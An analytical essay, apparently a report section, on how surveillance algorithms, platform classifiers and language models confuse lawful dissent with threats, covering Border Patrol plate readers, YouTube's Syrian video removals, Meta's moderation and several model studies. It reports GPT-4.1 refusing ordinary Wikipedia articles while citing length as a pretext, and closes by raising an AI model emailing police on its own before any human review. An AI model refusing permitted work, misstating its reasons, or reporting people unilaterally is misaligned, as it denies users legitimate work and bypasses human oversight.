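The US Border Patrol photographs number plates with cameras, some hidden in traffic barrels, and uses an algorithm to look for suspicious journeys. An Associated Press investigation, *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025), found that agents pass tips to local police, who then make what officers call "whisper stops", pulling the driver over for something else, such as speeding or a dangling air freshener.

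One feature comes close to counting refusal as danger. A former official said that the agency looked for "abnormal" routes and assessed whether drivers were deliberately avoiding its checkpoints. Smugglers have an obvious reason to avoid checkpoints, so doing so is probably better evidence of smuggling than a quick trip to the border and back, which the agency also considers suspicious. But people may also avoid checkpoints to save time or because they dislike being questioned. The reporters could not find out how the algorithm defines an abnormal route.

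Accounts of the programme's success conflict. One former agent claimed to have found contraband 85 percent of the time after learning which patterns to look for. A former official from another region knew of no successful seizure based on plate patterns alone. The agency gave no figures, but said that strict policies and constitutional protections govern its use of the cameras.

Two stops in Texas show that a driver's response may matter little once police have a tip. Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, who was delivering parcels to families in Mexico, agreed to a search. Officers found no contraband but arrested him over several thousand dollars in cash. His supervisor said the money had come from customers in Latino communities who usually pay in cash. Prosecutors brought no charges, and his employer estimates it spent $20,000 on legal fees.

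In March 2022 a Bexar County deputy stopped Alek Schott on his way home to Houston from a business trip and asked to search his truck. When Schott refused, deputies brought a drug-sniffing dog, which gave an alert. They searched the truck and found nothing illegal. The deputy remarked that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens".

The software's role in Schott's case is less clear. Reason's *Cops used AI surveillance to detain an innocent Texas driver* (2026) reports that plate readers flagged an abnormal driving pattern. *Federal Jury Shatters Texas Sheriff’s Illegal AI Spying Scheme* (Charles, 2026) reports that the tip came through a WhatsApp group from a man the deputy knew only as "Kiki", and that it also mentioned a woman Schott had dropped off at a hotel. An algorithm may have flagged the truck first, or a person may have looked up its journey.

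Schott sued, and on 28 September 2026 a federal jury found the county liable and awarded him $76. According to Putman (2026), in *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case*, the verdict rested on evidence that he had not committed the traffic violation and that the stop followed a county policy or custom. The verdict limits local police but does not restrict the Border Patrol's algorithm. Under *Whren v. United States* (1996), police may stop a driver who has broken a traffic rule, whatever their motive for the stop. So deputies could still act on a tip if they waited for a genuine violation, though they would need further grounds to prolong the stop for a dog sniff.

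Courts have been less willing to restrict the cameras themselves. In October 2026, a California judge dismissed a challenge to San Jose's network of more than 500 plate readers, which police can search without a warrant (Menconi, 2026, *Judge hands San Jose win in license plate reader case*). The judge followed an earlier ruling that drivers cannot reasonably expect privacy on public streets.

The Border Patrol's network was still running in California in early 2026, with as many as 40 readers on state highways, according to The Markup's *He saw an abandoned trailer. Then, he uncovered a surveillance network* (2026). James Cordero, who leaves water and food for migrants in the desert, worried that agents would track and question his fellow volunteers. That would bring the programme much closer to policing dissent, but Cordero was describing a fear and did not report that anyone had been stopped.

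### How much of the evidence concerns refusal?

There is little evidence that predictive policing in the United States treats refusal as danger. The evidence that software does so is one former official's account of checkpoint avoidance. Nothing in these American programmes resembles the Xinjiang platform's alert for a phone that has gone off-grid. The evidence that officers do so comes from the families in Pasco County, whose treatment the Tampa Bay Times uncovered, and from Alek Schott, whose lawsuit produced much of the evidence about his stop. The evidence on dissent is weaker still, consisting mainly of the political accusations about Quiet Skies.

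Police records make this hard to study. The deputy who stopped Schott testified that his reports describe such tips only as "prior knowledge", so researchers could not tell from them which stops began with an algorithm. A police force could fix that by recording the source of each tip, whether the driver refused a search, what officers did next and what they found. Auditors could then check whether drivers who refused waited longer or faced more searches than those who agreed, and whether officers found more contraband on the drivers who refused.

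## Why do content classifiers remove lawful dissent?

Police records seldom show why someone refused to cooperate, but people on social media often explain their reasons publicly. Social media companies search those posts for terrorist propaganda, threats and incitement to violence. They also remove some lawful dissent, including protest slogans and videos that activists filmed to expose attacks on civilians.

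### From upload to appeal

Suppose an activist in Syria reposts 20 seconds of an Islamic State video of armed men with prisoners, with the caption "These men took my brother. Does anyone recognise them?"

The platform's software may first compare the clip with known propaganda. It turns the pictures into hashes, strings of digits that work like fingerprints, and similar pictures produce similar hashes. The activist's copy will match the original because the frames are the same and the caption doesn't affect the hash. Members of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), founded by Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube, share a database of these hashes. One wrong entry can therefore cause mistakes at several companies, as *Caught in the Net* (Al Jaloud, Al Khatib et al., 2019) points out.

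If the original is not in the database, a classifier can still score the clip for how closely it resembles the propaganda in its training data. The company chooses the thresholds. It might remove anything that scores above 0.95, send anything between 0.7 and 0.95 to a human reviewer, and leave the rest up. Lower thresholds catch more propaganda, but also more posts like the activist's, which show the same flags and guns.

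A reviewer can take the caption into account if they know the language and the company's rules allow it. Reviewers also handle posts that other users report, whether or not software has flagged them. If the reviewer removes the clip, the activist may get a strike, and the company can restrict or close an account that gets enough strikes. The activist can appeal, but software may select which appeals a person reads.

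Human moderators also miss context. In 2017 Facebook removed an Emirati journalist's picture showing Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, under a Pride flag. The picture satirised Hezbollah's popularity with part of the political left, but moderators had instructions to remove most images of known terrorist leaders. The same year Facebook deleted a group called "Independence for Chechnya!" under its ban on terrorist organisations, although its own training manuals listed the separatist republic as allowed. The company called that deletion an error.

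### Syrian war videos

In June 2017 YouTube introduced machine-learning software to find extremist videos. The software flagged videos for human reviewers, who decided what to remove, according to an Associated Press journalist interviewed in Texas Public Radio's *YouTube Inadvertently Erases Syrian War Videos In Purge Of Extremist Propaganda* (2017). YouTube removed thousands of videos documenting violence in Syria, and staff had to restore some of them, according to ITPro's *YouTube wrongly removes Syria conflict videos*.

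VOX-Pol's *Vital Human Rights Evidence in Syria is Disappearing from YouTube* quotes a statement YouTube made that August, which said that over 75 percent of the videos it had removed for violent extremism in the past month were taken down "before receiving a single human flag". A flag here is a report from a user, so the figure does not show how many of the videos a reviewer watched. If reviewers did watch the Syrian videos, they approved the software's mistakes.

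At least 206,077 videos documenting rights violations became unavailable on YouTube between 2011 and May 2019, according to Al Jaloud and colleagues. They included 381 videos of airstrikes on hospitals and other medical facilities. The total covers six years before YouTube introduced its classifier, so it is not a count of classifier errors. Syrian Archive, a group that preserves such footage, tracks losses by comparing its own copies with what is still online, and it cannot tell from that comparison who removed a video or why. One decision can also remove many videos at once. Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative website Bellingcat, complained that "a few videos get wrongly flagged and a whole channel is deleted".

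The restorations are better evidence of error, since YouTube reversed those removals. Rudaw reported that by 2021 Syrian Archive had helped restore more than 650,000 videos removed since 2017. That figure probably still overstates the number of separate mistakes, because restoring a channel brings back videos that nobody had flagged. YouTube also restored the account of Raqqa Is Being Slaughtered Silently, an activist group that had documented Islamic State's abuses.

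Some of this material can serve as evidence in court. When the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant in 2017 for Mahmoud Al-Werfalli, a Libyan accused over 33 killings, the evidence for seven incidents came largely from videos on social media. Real propaganda can also help investigators. In Islamic State's video of the murder of the American journalist James Foley, they noticed that the killer was left-handed and had a British accent, which helped them identify a suspect. Human Rights Watch (2020) accepts that platforms should remove videos that incite violence but wants them to archive the footage for investigators.

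### Arabic and Hebrew posts in May 2021

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into wider violence, including Hamas rocket attacks on Israel and Israeli airstrikes on Gaza. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, commissioned the consultancy BSR to review how it moderated posts during the crisis. The review, published in September 2022, found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user.

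A per-user comparison does not by itself show that Meta's software was less accurate in Arabic. If 1,000 people write ten harmless posts each and another 1,000 write two each, a false positive rate of 1 percent produces 100 wrong removals in the first group and 20 in the second. BSR published no error rates, and it had no data on how much rule-breaking content each language contained.

BSR's other findings make lower accuracy plausible. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. BSR thought the Arabic classifiers were probably worse at the Palestinian dialect, partly because they had learned from the decisions of reviewers who lacked the language skills or cultural knowledge to judge posts in it. Meta may also have sent Palestinian posts to reviewers who spoke other dialects. A classifier trained on a reviewer's misunderstanding could repeat it on thousands of other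 posts.

In one of the most damaging mistakes, an employee of a Meta contractor added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags while copying terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. Meta's software then hid the hashtag from search results. People had been using it widely to discuss the Al-Aqsa Mosque, which Israeli police had entered during prayers a few days earlier.

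Meta's written rules also contributed to the removals, because its policy on dangerous organisations had no exception for praising a banned group's work as a government. Hamas governs Gaza, so a Gazan who praised the way it ran a public service could break the rule without supporting violence. A classifier that applied the policy more accurately would remove more of these posts.

BSR found no evidence of intentional bias, but found that Meta's policies and practices had unintentionally affected Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users differently. It also found that Meta had missed incitement in both Arabic and Hebrew, and had left up more rule-breaking content in Hebrew. Meta agreed to implement ten of BSR's 21 recommendations and parts of four more (Sissons, 2022, *An Independent Due Diligence Exercise into Meta’s Human Rights Impact*). At the time of the review, users who had not appealed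 a wrongful removal still had the strike on their accounts.

### "Death to Khamenei"

In July 2022 a member of a Facebook group supporting freedom for Iran posted a cartoon of the country's Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Khamenei, with his beard forming a fist around a chained woman. The caption used the phrase "marg bar" against Khamenei. The phrase literally means "death to", but Iranian protesters commonly use it to mean "down with".

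The Oversight Board's *Iran protest slogan* (2023) describes what followed. The Board is a body that can overturn Meta's decisions about individual posts.

| Step | Who or what acted |
|---|---|
| Reported the post as hate speech | Another Facebook user |
| Removed it as a threat of violence | A human reviewer |
| Barred the author from posting for a week, and from posting in groups for 30 days | Automatic penalties |
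| Closed the author's appeal unread | Software |
| Restored the post in August | Meta staff, after the Board took the case |

By August, the restrictions had expired, and the post could no longer serve its immediate purpose. The author had published it just before an official "National Day of Hijab and Chastity" that critics use for protest.

A human reviewer, not a classifier, removed the slogan. The reviewer followed Meta's internal guidance, which said to remove any post that combined "death to" with a "high-risk person", a category that included heads of state, whatever the context. Meta allowed the phrase against most other targets, on the grounds that death "is not itself a method of violence". A simple program could have applied this rule, which left the reviewer with little more discretion than a program would have.

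Meta told the Oversight Board that it needs "bright-line" rules that thousands of reviewers can apply consistently. In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Involving a Cartoon Depicting Iran's Supreme Leader*, the company adds that it has limited ability to know what a speaker intends. This argument has some merit, and the Board itself thought a universal rule on "death to" was impossible. For example, it would not treat "marg bar Salman Rushdie" ("death to Salman Rushdie") as rhetoric, because there is a fatwa against the novelist and people have tried to kill him.

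The Board wanted an exception for the Khamenei slogan during protests in Iran. This is still a bright-line rule, but one written by people who know how Iranians use the phrase. Meta had already made the same exception temporarily three times, in 2019 and 2021, and it accepted the recommendation. The Board later found about 30 percent more Instagram posts containing the slogan, but no significant change on Facebook, according to Meta's *Empowering Political Speech During Protests*. Fewer removals would explain the increase on Instagram, though people may also have been using the slogan more.

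The Oversight Board similarly decided that posts containing "kill the Indian" and "kill a fascist" did not break the rules, because each post as a whole drew attention to violence rather than urging it. In another Iranian case, Meta treated a figurative statement as a threat and removed a video of a man confronting a woman for not wearing the hijab, and the Board overturned the removal.

### A threat that stayed up

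Dissenters also receive real threats, and Meta sometimes leaves those up. In July 2024 an influential member of La Resistencia, a Peruvian group known for intimidating and attacking activists, posted a photograph of a well-known human rights defender, altered, probably with AI, to show blood running down her face. A user reported the post, a human reviewer left it up, and software closed the appeal, according to the Oversight Board's *Content Targeting Human Rights Defender in Peru*.

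Meta argued that the picture probably meant the woman had "blood on her hands", which would make it political criticism. The Board unanimously rejected this reading and noted that her hands were not visible. It ruled that Meta should have removed the post as a threat.

The cause was much the same as in the Iranian case, although here the error was leaving a threat up rather than removing lawful speech. Meta's rule on veiled threats requires local knowledge, so only its specialist teams may apply it, and the ordinary reviewer could not pass the post on to them. Stricter enforcement of banned phrases would not have caught the photograph, because the threat did not depend on one. The Board asked Meta to measure every year how often it misses threats against human rights defenders and how often it wrongly removes political speech. Measuring only wrongful removals would be risky, because a company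 can reduce them by leaving more threats up.

### What counts as extremism?

Researchers and governments define "extremism" in quite different ways, while "threat" has a fairly settled meaning by comparison. *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) uses "extremism" only for ideologies that promote violence against an out-group (people outside the speaker's group). It uses "radical content" for material that opposes a political, social or religious system. *Beyond the pale* (Nikolaev and Mattheis, 2026) compares three other definitions, from the UK government and the researchers J.M. Berger and Alex Schmid.

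In an invented example, someone in a country where voting is voluntary posts, "Parliament only serves landlords. Tenants, don't vote on Thursday, and keep refusing until this whole system is gone." The author is calling for a lawful election boycott. A careful reader might apply each definition as follows.

| Definition | What it covers | Does the post fit? |
|---|---|---|
| "Extremism" in de Kock and colleagues | Ideologies that promote violence against an out-group | No |
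| "Radical content" in de Kock and colleagues | Opposition to a political, social or religious system | Yes |
| UK government | Promoting an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance that aims, for instance, to replace liberal democracy | Probably not, unless criticism of landlords counts as hatred |
| Berger | Belief that one group can never succeed without hostile action against another, which may be verbal | Doubtful |
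| Schmid | Politics unacceptable to the moderate mainstream, with typical traits such as being anti-constitutional and "non-compromising" | Quite possibly |

Schmid's definition causes the most problems for people who refuse to cooperate. It lists political violence as a typical trait, one of many, but doesn't require it. The definition could therefore cover a boycott that lasts until its demands are met, because such a boycott is by nature uncompromising.

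Graded labels can help. The Counter dataset, a set of English, French and Arabic posts that researchers use to train classifiers, has six levels of radicalisation: neutral, expression of radical views, radical propaganda, affiliation with radical groups, dehumanisation, and calls for action against others. The tenants' post would probably belong on the second level. A separate five-point scale records how urgently someone should intervene, starting at no action needed. An operator that keeps the grades can leave the post alone. If it merges everything above "neutral" into one category, the election boycott and a call to attack people get the same label.

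Nikolaev and Mattheis tested how much the wording matters by having language models apply their three definitions to 200,000 documents from a public collection of AI training text. Gemma 4 flagged 195 documents under the UK definition, 205 under Schmid's and 301 under Berger's. Changing the model could make a bigger difference than changing the definition, as Llama 3.3 flagged 587 under the UK definition. Llama 3.3 also flagged more documents under Berger's definition alone than when told to find anything that met at least one of the three, which is logically inconsistent.

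Mattheis, a specialist in extremist speech, then read 30 of the texts that Gemma 4 had flagged and a second model had confirmed. Only ten were extremist, and another six were hate speech. The rest included four news articles and a text that argued against extremism. Mattheis could not classify four others without knowing their context, but they appeared to be local political discussions from outside Europe and the English-speaking world. The researchers had instructed the models to ignore the source and author, so the models could not consider whether a text came from a newspaper. Thirty texts is a small sample, and nobody was removing posts because of these flags. Still, a second model's agreement was weak evidence that a text was extremist.

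### The Home Office's 99.995 percent

In February 2018 the UK Home Office announced a tool that could detect 94 percent of Islamic State's video propaganda with "99.995% accuracy". The department's *New technology revealed to help fight terrorist content online* explains that if the tool analysed a million randomly selected videos, only 50 would need further human review.

Fifty in a million is 0.005 percent, so "accuracy" here seems to mean the share of randomly chosen videos that the tool does not flag. That result is impressive, and reviewers could cope with it, since a platform with five million uploads a day would have about 250 flags to check.

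The announcement does not give the tool's precision. If one upload in 100,000 were Islamic State propaganda, a million uploads would contain ten such videos. The tool would catch about nine and flag about 50 harmless videos, so its precision would be about 16 percent. If one upload in 1,000 were propaganda, precision would be about 95 percent.

The overall figure could also hide a high error rate on news reports and activists' recordings that contain Islamic State footage. If a million harmless videos included 100 of these, the tool could wrongly flag 50 of them and still achieve 99.995 percent, as long as it flagged no other harmless videos. The Home Office published no separate result for such videos.

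It is also unclear whether a video would stay online during human review. The Home Office said platforms could build the tool into the upload process and stop most propaganda "before it ever reaches the internet". If a platform blocks videos before reviewing them, a wrongly flagged one stays offline until a reviewer clears it.

### Combining several signals

One way to reduce false positives is to require several signs of danger at once. GIFCT tried this in 2022, using lists of keywords to find posts about attacks in progress. It collected 82,440 public posts and articles that contained terms from its lists. Then it kept only those that had a term linked to Islamist extremism or white supremacy, a word for mass violence, and a word such as "breaking" that suggested something was happening now.

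The stricter filter cut the total to 1,078, but most of the remaining items were still irrelevant. About 18 percent of the 511 news items with a white supremacist keyword concerned a relevant attack or threat, and most of these reported arrests and trials. Car reviews got through because "AWD" can stand for the neo-Nazi group Atomwaffen Division or for all-wheel drive, and one reviewer praised a car's "stealth bomber appearance". The stricter filter did not improve recall. Only four of the ten Islamist attacks that GIFCT alerted its members to during the trial appeared in the data.

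GIFCT used simple word lists and had no access to the platforms' internal data, so a large company could probably do better. Still, the trial suggests that this method would help some dissenters more than others. A call to boycott an election is unlikely to contain a word for mass violence, so the combined filter should usually ignore it. People who report violence get less protection, because their posts contain the same words as an attacker's. Articles about police brutality were among the false positives that remained after all three filters.

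### The case for removing first

Platforms rely on automation largely because of volume. In 2017 users were uploading 400 hours of video to YouTube every minute, more than any workforce could have watched before publication. By 2018 the company was removing about 90,000 videos a day for all kinds of violations.

Propaganda also spreads quickly. The Home Office cited research showing that a third of links to Islamic State propaganda go out within an hour of its release, and most within two hours. In 2019 a gunman in Christchurch, New Zealand, broadcast his attack live, and copies spread around the world. If a platform takes a day to review a video like that carefully, most of the harm will have happened by then. That year the European Commission was also seeking to fine companies that failed to act on extremist content within an hour, which would make it costly to hesitate over a doubtful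 video.

It is less clear how far existing law forces companies to remove posts. BSR accepts that Meta must obey the US ban on giving "material support" to listed foreign terrorist organisations. But Al Jaloud and colleagues had already written in 2019 that the US government was not publicly known to treat hosting such a group on a free platform as material support, and that American courts had consistently refused to hold platforms liable. BSR asked Meta to explain publicly how it interprets its obligations.

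The argument that platforms must act quickly is strongest for new footage of an attack and much weaker for a recording like the one of Syrian government forces shelling a hospital in Tafas in 2012, which later became unavailable on YouTube. Even when a platform has to act within minutes, it can hide a video, keep a copy, and wait for a proper review before punishing the person who posted it. Meta separated removal from punishment in May 2022, when it told its internal teams to take down the Khamenei slogan without issuing a strike. But it did not extend the exception to ordinary reviewers, so the person who posted the cartoon two months later still got a strike.

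## Can language models tell dissent from violence?

Small language models usually recognise a protest when the description is plain. They do worse when the description contains loaded words, or when a post criticises abuse in the same angry language as the abuse. The models tested were far weaker than the best of late 2026, which may do much better.

### Protests, riots and battles in West Africa

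*Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026) tested six models on reports of political conflict in Nigeria and Cameroon. The reports came from ACLED, a project that collects and checks short descriptions of conflict events. Each model read 1,000 descriptions per country, dated 2020 to 2024, and sorted each into one of ACLED's six categories: violence against civilians, battles, explosions and other remote violence, protests, riots, and "strategic developments", which include arrests, curfews and looting.

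Four were general-purpose models that anyone can download, with 3 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Muki and Owolabi made the other two, AfroConfliBERT and AfroConfliLLAMA, by fine-tuning existing models (training them further for a particular task). They used 81,104 African events that ACLED had labelled.

| Model | Accuracy, Nigeria | Accuracy, Cameroon | Battles labelled as violence against civilians, Cameroon |
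|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.4% | 61.8% | 18.29% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.5% | 68.8% | 10.32% |
| Mistral 7B | 79.3% | 69.9% | 4.72% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 76.0% | 66.2% | 4.13% |
| AfroConfliBERT | 97.2% | 94.3% | 0.59% |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | 97.0% | 96.4% | 0.29% |

The models recognised real protests almost perfectly in both countries. Muki and Owolabi list 40 events on which the models disagreed, and none was really a protest. These results suggest that the models rarely mistook a plainly described protest for an attack. The test may have included few protests, though, since an appendix mentions only 21 in Nigeria.

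Some models also applied the protest label far too widely. OLMo's F1 score for protests was 0.72 in Nigeria but only 0.19 in Cameroon. If it recognised nearly every real protest in Cameroon, that score means roughly eight in nine of the events it called protests there were something else. The mislabelled events included separatists kidnapping students. Three of the general models also gave the protest label to an incident in Owerri, Nigeria, in which armed men fired shots to enforce a "sit-at-home", a shutdown during which people stay indoors. A detector that made these errors would miss real violence rather than put protesters under suspicion.

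Riots were harder to classify. In one case, youths clashed with police during a burial procession in Amakohia, Nigeria, and one person was injured. ACLED recorded this as a riot, but Mistral and OLMo labelled it a protest, and Gemma and Llama labelled it violence against civilians. Both fine-tuned models correctly labelled it a riot. In the published examples, models mislabelled some riots as protests, but never the reverse.

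Gemma tended to choose a graver label than ACLED. It labelled 62 of Cameroon's 339 battles as violence against civilians, and never made the reverse mistake on 362 attacks on civilians. ACLED's battles are fights between armed groups, so this error did not affect dissenters. The prompt may have contributed, since it named the six categories without defining them. In one Nigerian case, gunmen killed three police officers and abducted some expatriates. ACLED classes this as a battle, but someone who had not read its rules could easily agree with Gemma that it was violence against civilians.

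Adding worked examples to the prompt did not reliably help. With five examples per category, the share of Cameroon's battles that Llama mislabelled in this way fell from 10.3 to 3.5 percent. But the share rose from 4.1 to 11.2 percent for OLMo and from 4.7 to 10.6 percent for Mistral.

### Loaded words

Muki and Owolabi then edited descriptions of fairly clear-cut events to see whether the labels would change. Some edits added words that condemned one side, such as "unprovoked". For comparison, others made neutral changes, such as replacing "Monday" with "Tuesday". The table shows how often each edit changed a model's label, with all six models pooled.

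| Edit | Nigeria | Cameroon |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral change | 4.4% | 12.2% |
| "Using excessive force" | 19.3% | 14.9% |
| "Unprovoked" | 21.1% | 16.7% |

In the study's most striking result, the phrase "violating human rights" changed four of six labels (66.7 percent) in Cameroon. The test included six models, so all six trials may have used the same event. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 96 percent.

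The Nigerian figures in the table are more reliable, since each comes from 114 trials. In Cameroon, neither phrase in the table changed labels much more often than the neutral edits did. The general models accounted for most of the label changes. In Nigeria, condemning words changed 34.2 percent of OLMo's labels and 7.9 percent of AfroConfliBERT's. They changed none of AfroConfliBERT's labels in Cameroon.

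Some changed labels may be justified, since "using excessive force" is an allegation about what happened and a careful reader might take it into account. But whoever writes the report can add such a phrase without evidence. If officers describe a scuffle at a march as an unprovoked attack, a model this sensitive to wording may repeat their judgment, and their supervisors may then treat its label as a second opinion.

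A model's explanation may not reveal the problem. When an edit changed Mistral's label, the stated reasons also changed in 81 percent of cases but mentioned the added words in only 8 percent. A reviewer would usually have seen a plausible explanation that left out the likely cause.

Sending the doubtful cases to people would help, but people would have to handle about 47 percent of the events in Cameroon for a general model to exceed 80 percent accuracy there.

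### State forces and other armed groups

Fine-tuning made the models much less sensitive to wording, but Muki and Owolabi conclude that it left them biased towards governments. For events in Nigeria, AfroConfliLLAMA applied the label "violence against civilians" 31.7 percentage points less often when state forces were involved than when other armed groups were.

This comparison doesn't control for what each side had done. AfroConfliLLAMA was 97 percent accurate on 1,000 Nigerian events, half of them involving state forces, so it made about 30 mistakes. Even if all 30 were in one group of 500 and all widened the gap, they would add only 6 percentage points to it. Most of the gap must therefore come from ACLED's own labels.

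Comparing error rates is fairer and shows smaller differences, not all of which favour the state. AfroConfliLLAMA detected violence against civilians in Nigeria 6.6 percentage points less often when state forces were responsible. In Cameroon, AfroConfliBERT was 8.4 percentage points more likely to mislabel state forces' actions as such violence.

The general models had some larger gaps. In Nigeria, Mistral identified violence against civilians 22.5 points less often when the state was responsible, and Llama wrongly labelled the actions of non-state groups as such violence 17.7 points more often than those of the state. Muki and Owolabi worry that errors like Llama's could criminalise peaceful protesters. That is possible, but they define non-state actors as organised armed groups and do not report a separate figure for protests.

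### Criticism mistaken for abuse

In April 2022 a British newspaper reported a claim that Angela Rayner, a senior Labour politician, had crossed and uncrossed her legs in Parliament to distract the prime minister. Some people on Twitter joined in, and others condemned the story as sexist. *Online Anti-sexist Speech* (Dutta and Banducci, 2025) tested whether language models could tell the two groups apart.

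They collected 1,343 tweets about female members of the UK Parliament from around eight controversies that year. Human annotators had labelled 112 of the tweets sexist, 108 anti-sexist and 1,123 neither. Five open models, with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, then classified the tweets using four prompts.

Mistral had the highest accuracy, 84.4 percent, but a program that labelled everything "neither" would have scored 83.6 percent. Macro-F1 is a better measure because it averages the F1 scores of the three categories, giving the two rare ones as much weight as the common one. Mistral's best macro-F1 was 53.6 percent, compared with about 30 percent for labelling everything "neither". Mistral could therefore partly distinguish the categories, but not nearly well enough to moderate a platform.

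Dutta and Banducci report that models often labelled anti-sexist tweets as sexist, though they do not give a rate. In one example, a user wrote that Conservatives were terrified of a politician and had therefore "resorted to misogynist slurs". A model labelled the tweet sexist, although it condemns the slurs. In the month of the Rayner story, the sample contained 60 anti-sexist tweets and 47 sexist ones, so a filter that removed both kinds at the same rate would have removed more anti-sexist tweets than sexist ones.

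One annotator labelled each of the first 833 tweets. Three annotators labelled each of the other 510, and when they split two to one, Dutta and Banducci used the label that only one of them had chosen. They wanted to preserve less common readings, since people reasonably disagree about sexism. As a result, if two annotators called a tweet anti-sexist and the third chose "neither", a model that agreed with the majority counted as wrong.

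The scores may therefore understate how often the models' labels matched those of most annotators. But the unusual voting rule cannot explain the most worrying error, which was labelling anti-sexist tweets as sexist. No tweet received both a "sexist" and an "anti-sexist" label from the annotators, so whenever a model made this error, its label matched none of the annotators' labels for that tweet.

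Longer instructions and examples did not consistently improve the results. The models were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so a platform could not safely rely on their confidence to decide which posts a person should check.

### Models that change between versions

Another problem is that companies can change commercial models after customers have tested them. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system that prompts models every two weeks to repeat the same 3,121 Wikipedia articles on social issues and records which ones they refuse.

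In the summer of 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 percent of the articles. Its successor, GPT-5, which OpenAI had said would refuse less, refused 1.2 percent. The researchers did not count the times GPT-5 offered a summary or left out a passage without openly refusing, so the real difference may be smaller.

"Protests and Uprisings" was among the politics and government topics that GPT-4.1 refused most often. The Chinese model DeepSeek also refused it often when prompted in Chinese. These refusals do not show that either model classified protest as a threat. GPT-4.1 gave article length as the reason for about 70 percent of its refusals, although it repeated many longer articles.

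The researchers also tested a separate OpenAI classifier that is closer to a threat detector because it checks text for violence, hate and other harmful content. It flagged 2.4 percent of the articles, mostly for violence. These included one about human rights violations in Turkmenistan and one that described the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. YouTube's software made a similar mistake with the Syrian war videos.

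Some refusal rates changed without any announcement. In late August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles on Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent. Each topic had only about ten articles, so the rise probably involved about four of them. GPT-5's refusals on Israel did not rise, but in early September it began refusing two articles on abortion.

Chance can also produce such changes, because a model may answer the same request differently each time. Dai and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 an article on anti-abortion movements 100 times, and it refused 75 times, although it had not refused the article previously. A single test could easily have led to the wrong conclusion.

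An operator that uses a commercial model to screen messages would need to repeat its tests after every update and run each test several times. One round of tests with GPT-5 cost the researchers $150 to $210.

### What greater capability should fix

None of these studies tested the best models of late 2026, and none tested how any model judges a boycott, a refusal to answer police questions or an act of civil disobedience. ACLED's six categories have no obvious place for a boycott. The results therefore do not show how well current frontier models would handle such cases, and it would be a mistake to assume that they fail.

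Errors that come from misreading should become less common as models improve. One tweet in Dutta and Banducci's sample said of a female politician, "But she is the right gender." Annotators saw the sarcasm and labelled the tweet sexist, but a model interpreted it as support. A more capable model should understand such sarcasm more often. It should also distinguish using a slur from mentioning one to condemn it.

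A more capable model could also make more use of context. Given the whole conversation, it could identify an angry reply as a defense of the person under attack. It might also understand a dialect or local slogan that an ordinary moderator does not. This argument rests on what capable models can do in general, and these studies did not test it.

The West African results offer some indirect support. AfroConfliLLAMA, a fine-tuned version of a general Llama model, was 96.4 percent accurate in Cameroon, while the general model was 68.8 percent accurate on the same descriptions. Unless AfroConfliLLAMA's training data included some of the test events, the descriptions must usually have contained enough information to classify the events correctly. The general model mostly lacked knowledge of how ACLED distinguishes its categories, which a more capable model might learn from a page of clear definitions.

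### What greater capability need not fix

A model that follows a bad definition more accurately can produce more wrong flags. Under Meta's 2022 rule on "death to", even a model that interpreted Iranian protest slogans perfectly would have had to remove the cartoon of Khamenei. Its output could note that the rule seemed wrong, but that would help only if someone at Meta read the note and had the authority to act on it.

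Increasing a model's size alone may also do little to improve its agreement with human labels when those labels are disputed. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of Llama 3.1 on 10,000 statements that people had labelled as hateful or not. The version with 8 billion parameters agreed with the labels 77.4 percent of the time, and the one with 70 billion agreed 78.0 percent of the time. People define hate speech differently, so no model can agree with everyone, though both models may also misread statements in similar ways.

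More capable models may also be better at adopting a slanted point of view. Civelli and colleagues told models to answer as invented people with strong political opinions, then showed them 688 hateful statements about political groups.

| Llama 3.1 version and point of view | Flagged hate against left-wingers | Flagged hate against right-wingers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, left | 60.5% | 56.6% |
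| 8 billion parameters, right | 42.0% | 42.5% |
| 70 billion parameters, left | 61.2% | 63.1% |
| 70 billion parameters, right | 41.4% | 75.9% |

The smaller model flagged more hate against both groups when it answered as someone on the left. How much the larger model flagged depended on which side was under attack, especially when it answered as someone on the right. Every statement in this test was hateful, so the test measured how much hate the models missed, not how often they wrongly flagged lawful speech. Even so, an operator who writes a partisan prompt might get more partisan results from a stronger model. Overall accuracy might not reveal this, since the political roles changed it by about one point or less on the 10,000 general statements.

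Some errors come from missing facts. One tweet that annotators labelled sexist read, in part, "Here is a nice photo for you", followed by a link. A text-only model cannot see the photo, so it has to guess what the author meant. Similarly, a threat detector that receives only a record of a switched-off phone has to guess why it was switched off. A more capable model could do better if the operator let it look for more evidence, but that would mean investigating someone over a lawful choice.

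A slanted description leaves out facts and uses loaded words. A capable model might notice that "unprovoked" is only the writer's opinion and give it less weight. But if an officer's report says that marchers threw bottles and omits that police had charged them first, the text contains no clue that anything is missing. To learn about the charge, the model would need someone to supply video, a witness statement or the marchers' own account.

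## When should an AI system report a person?

A language model that mistakes an angry message for a threat can do a great deal of harm if a company then gives the writer's name and address to the police, but little if nobody acts on the mistake.

A report usually starts when software flags a conversation. The company's staff then read it and decide whether to contact the police. But an AI model that can send emails could also send a report itself, before any person has looked at the evidence.

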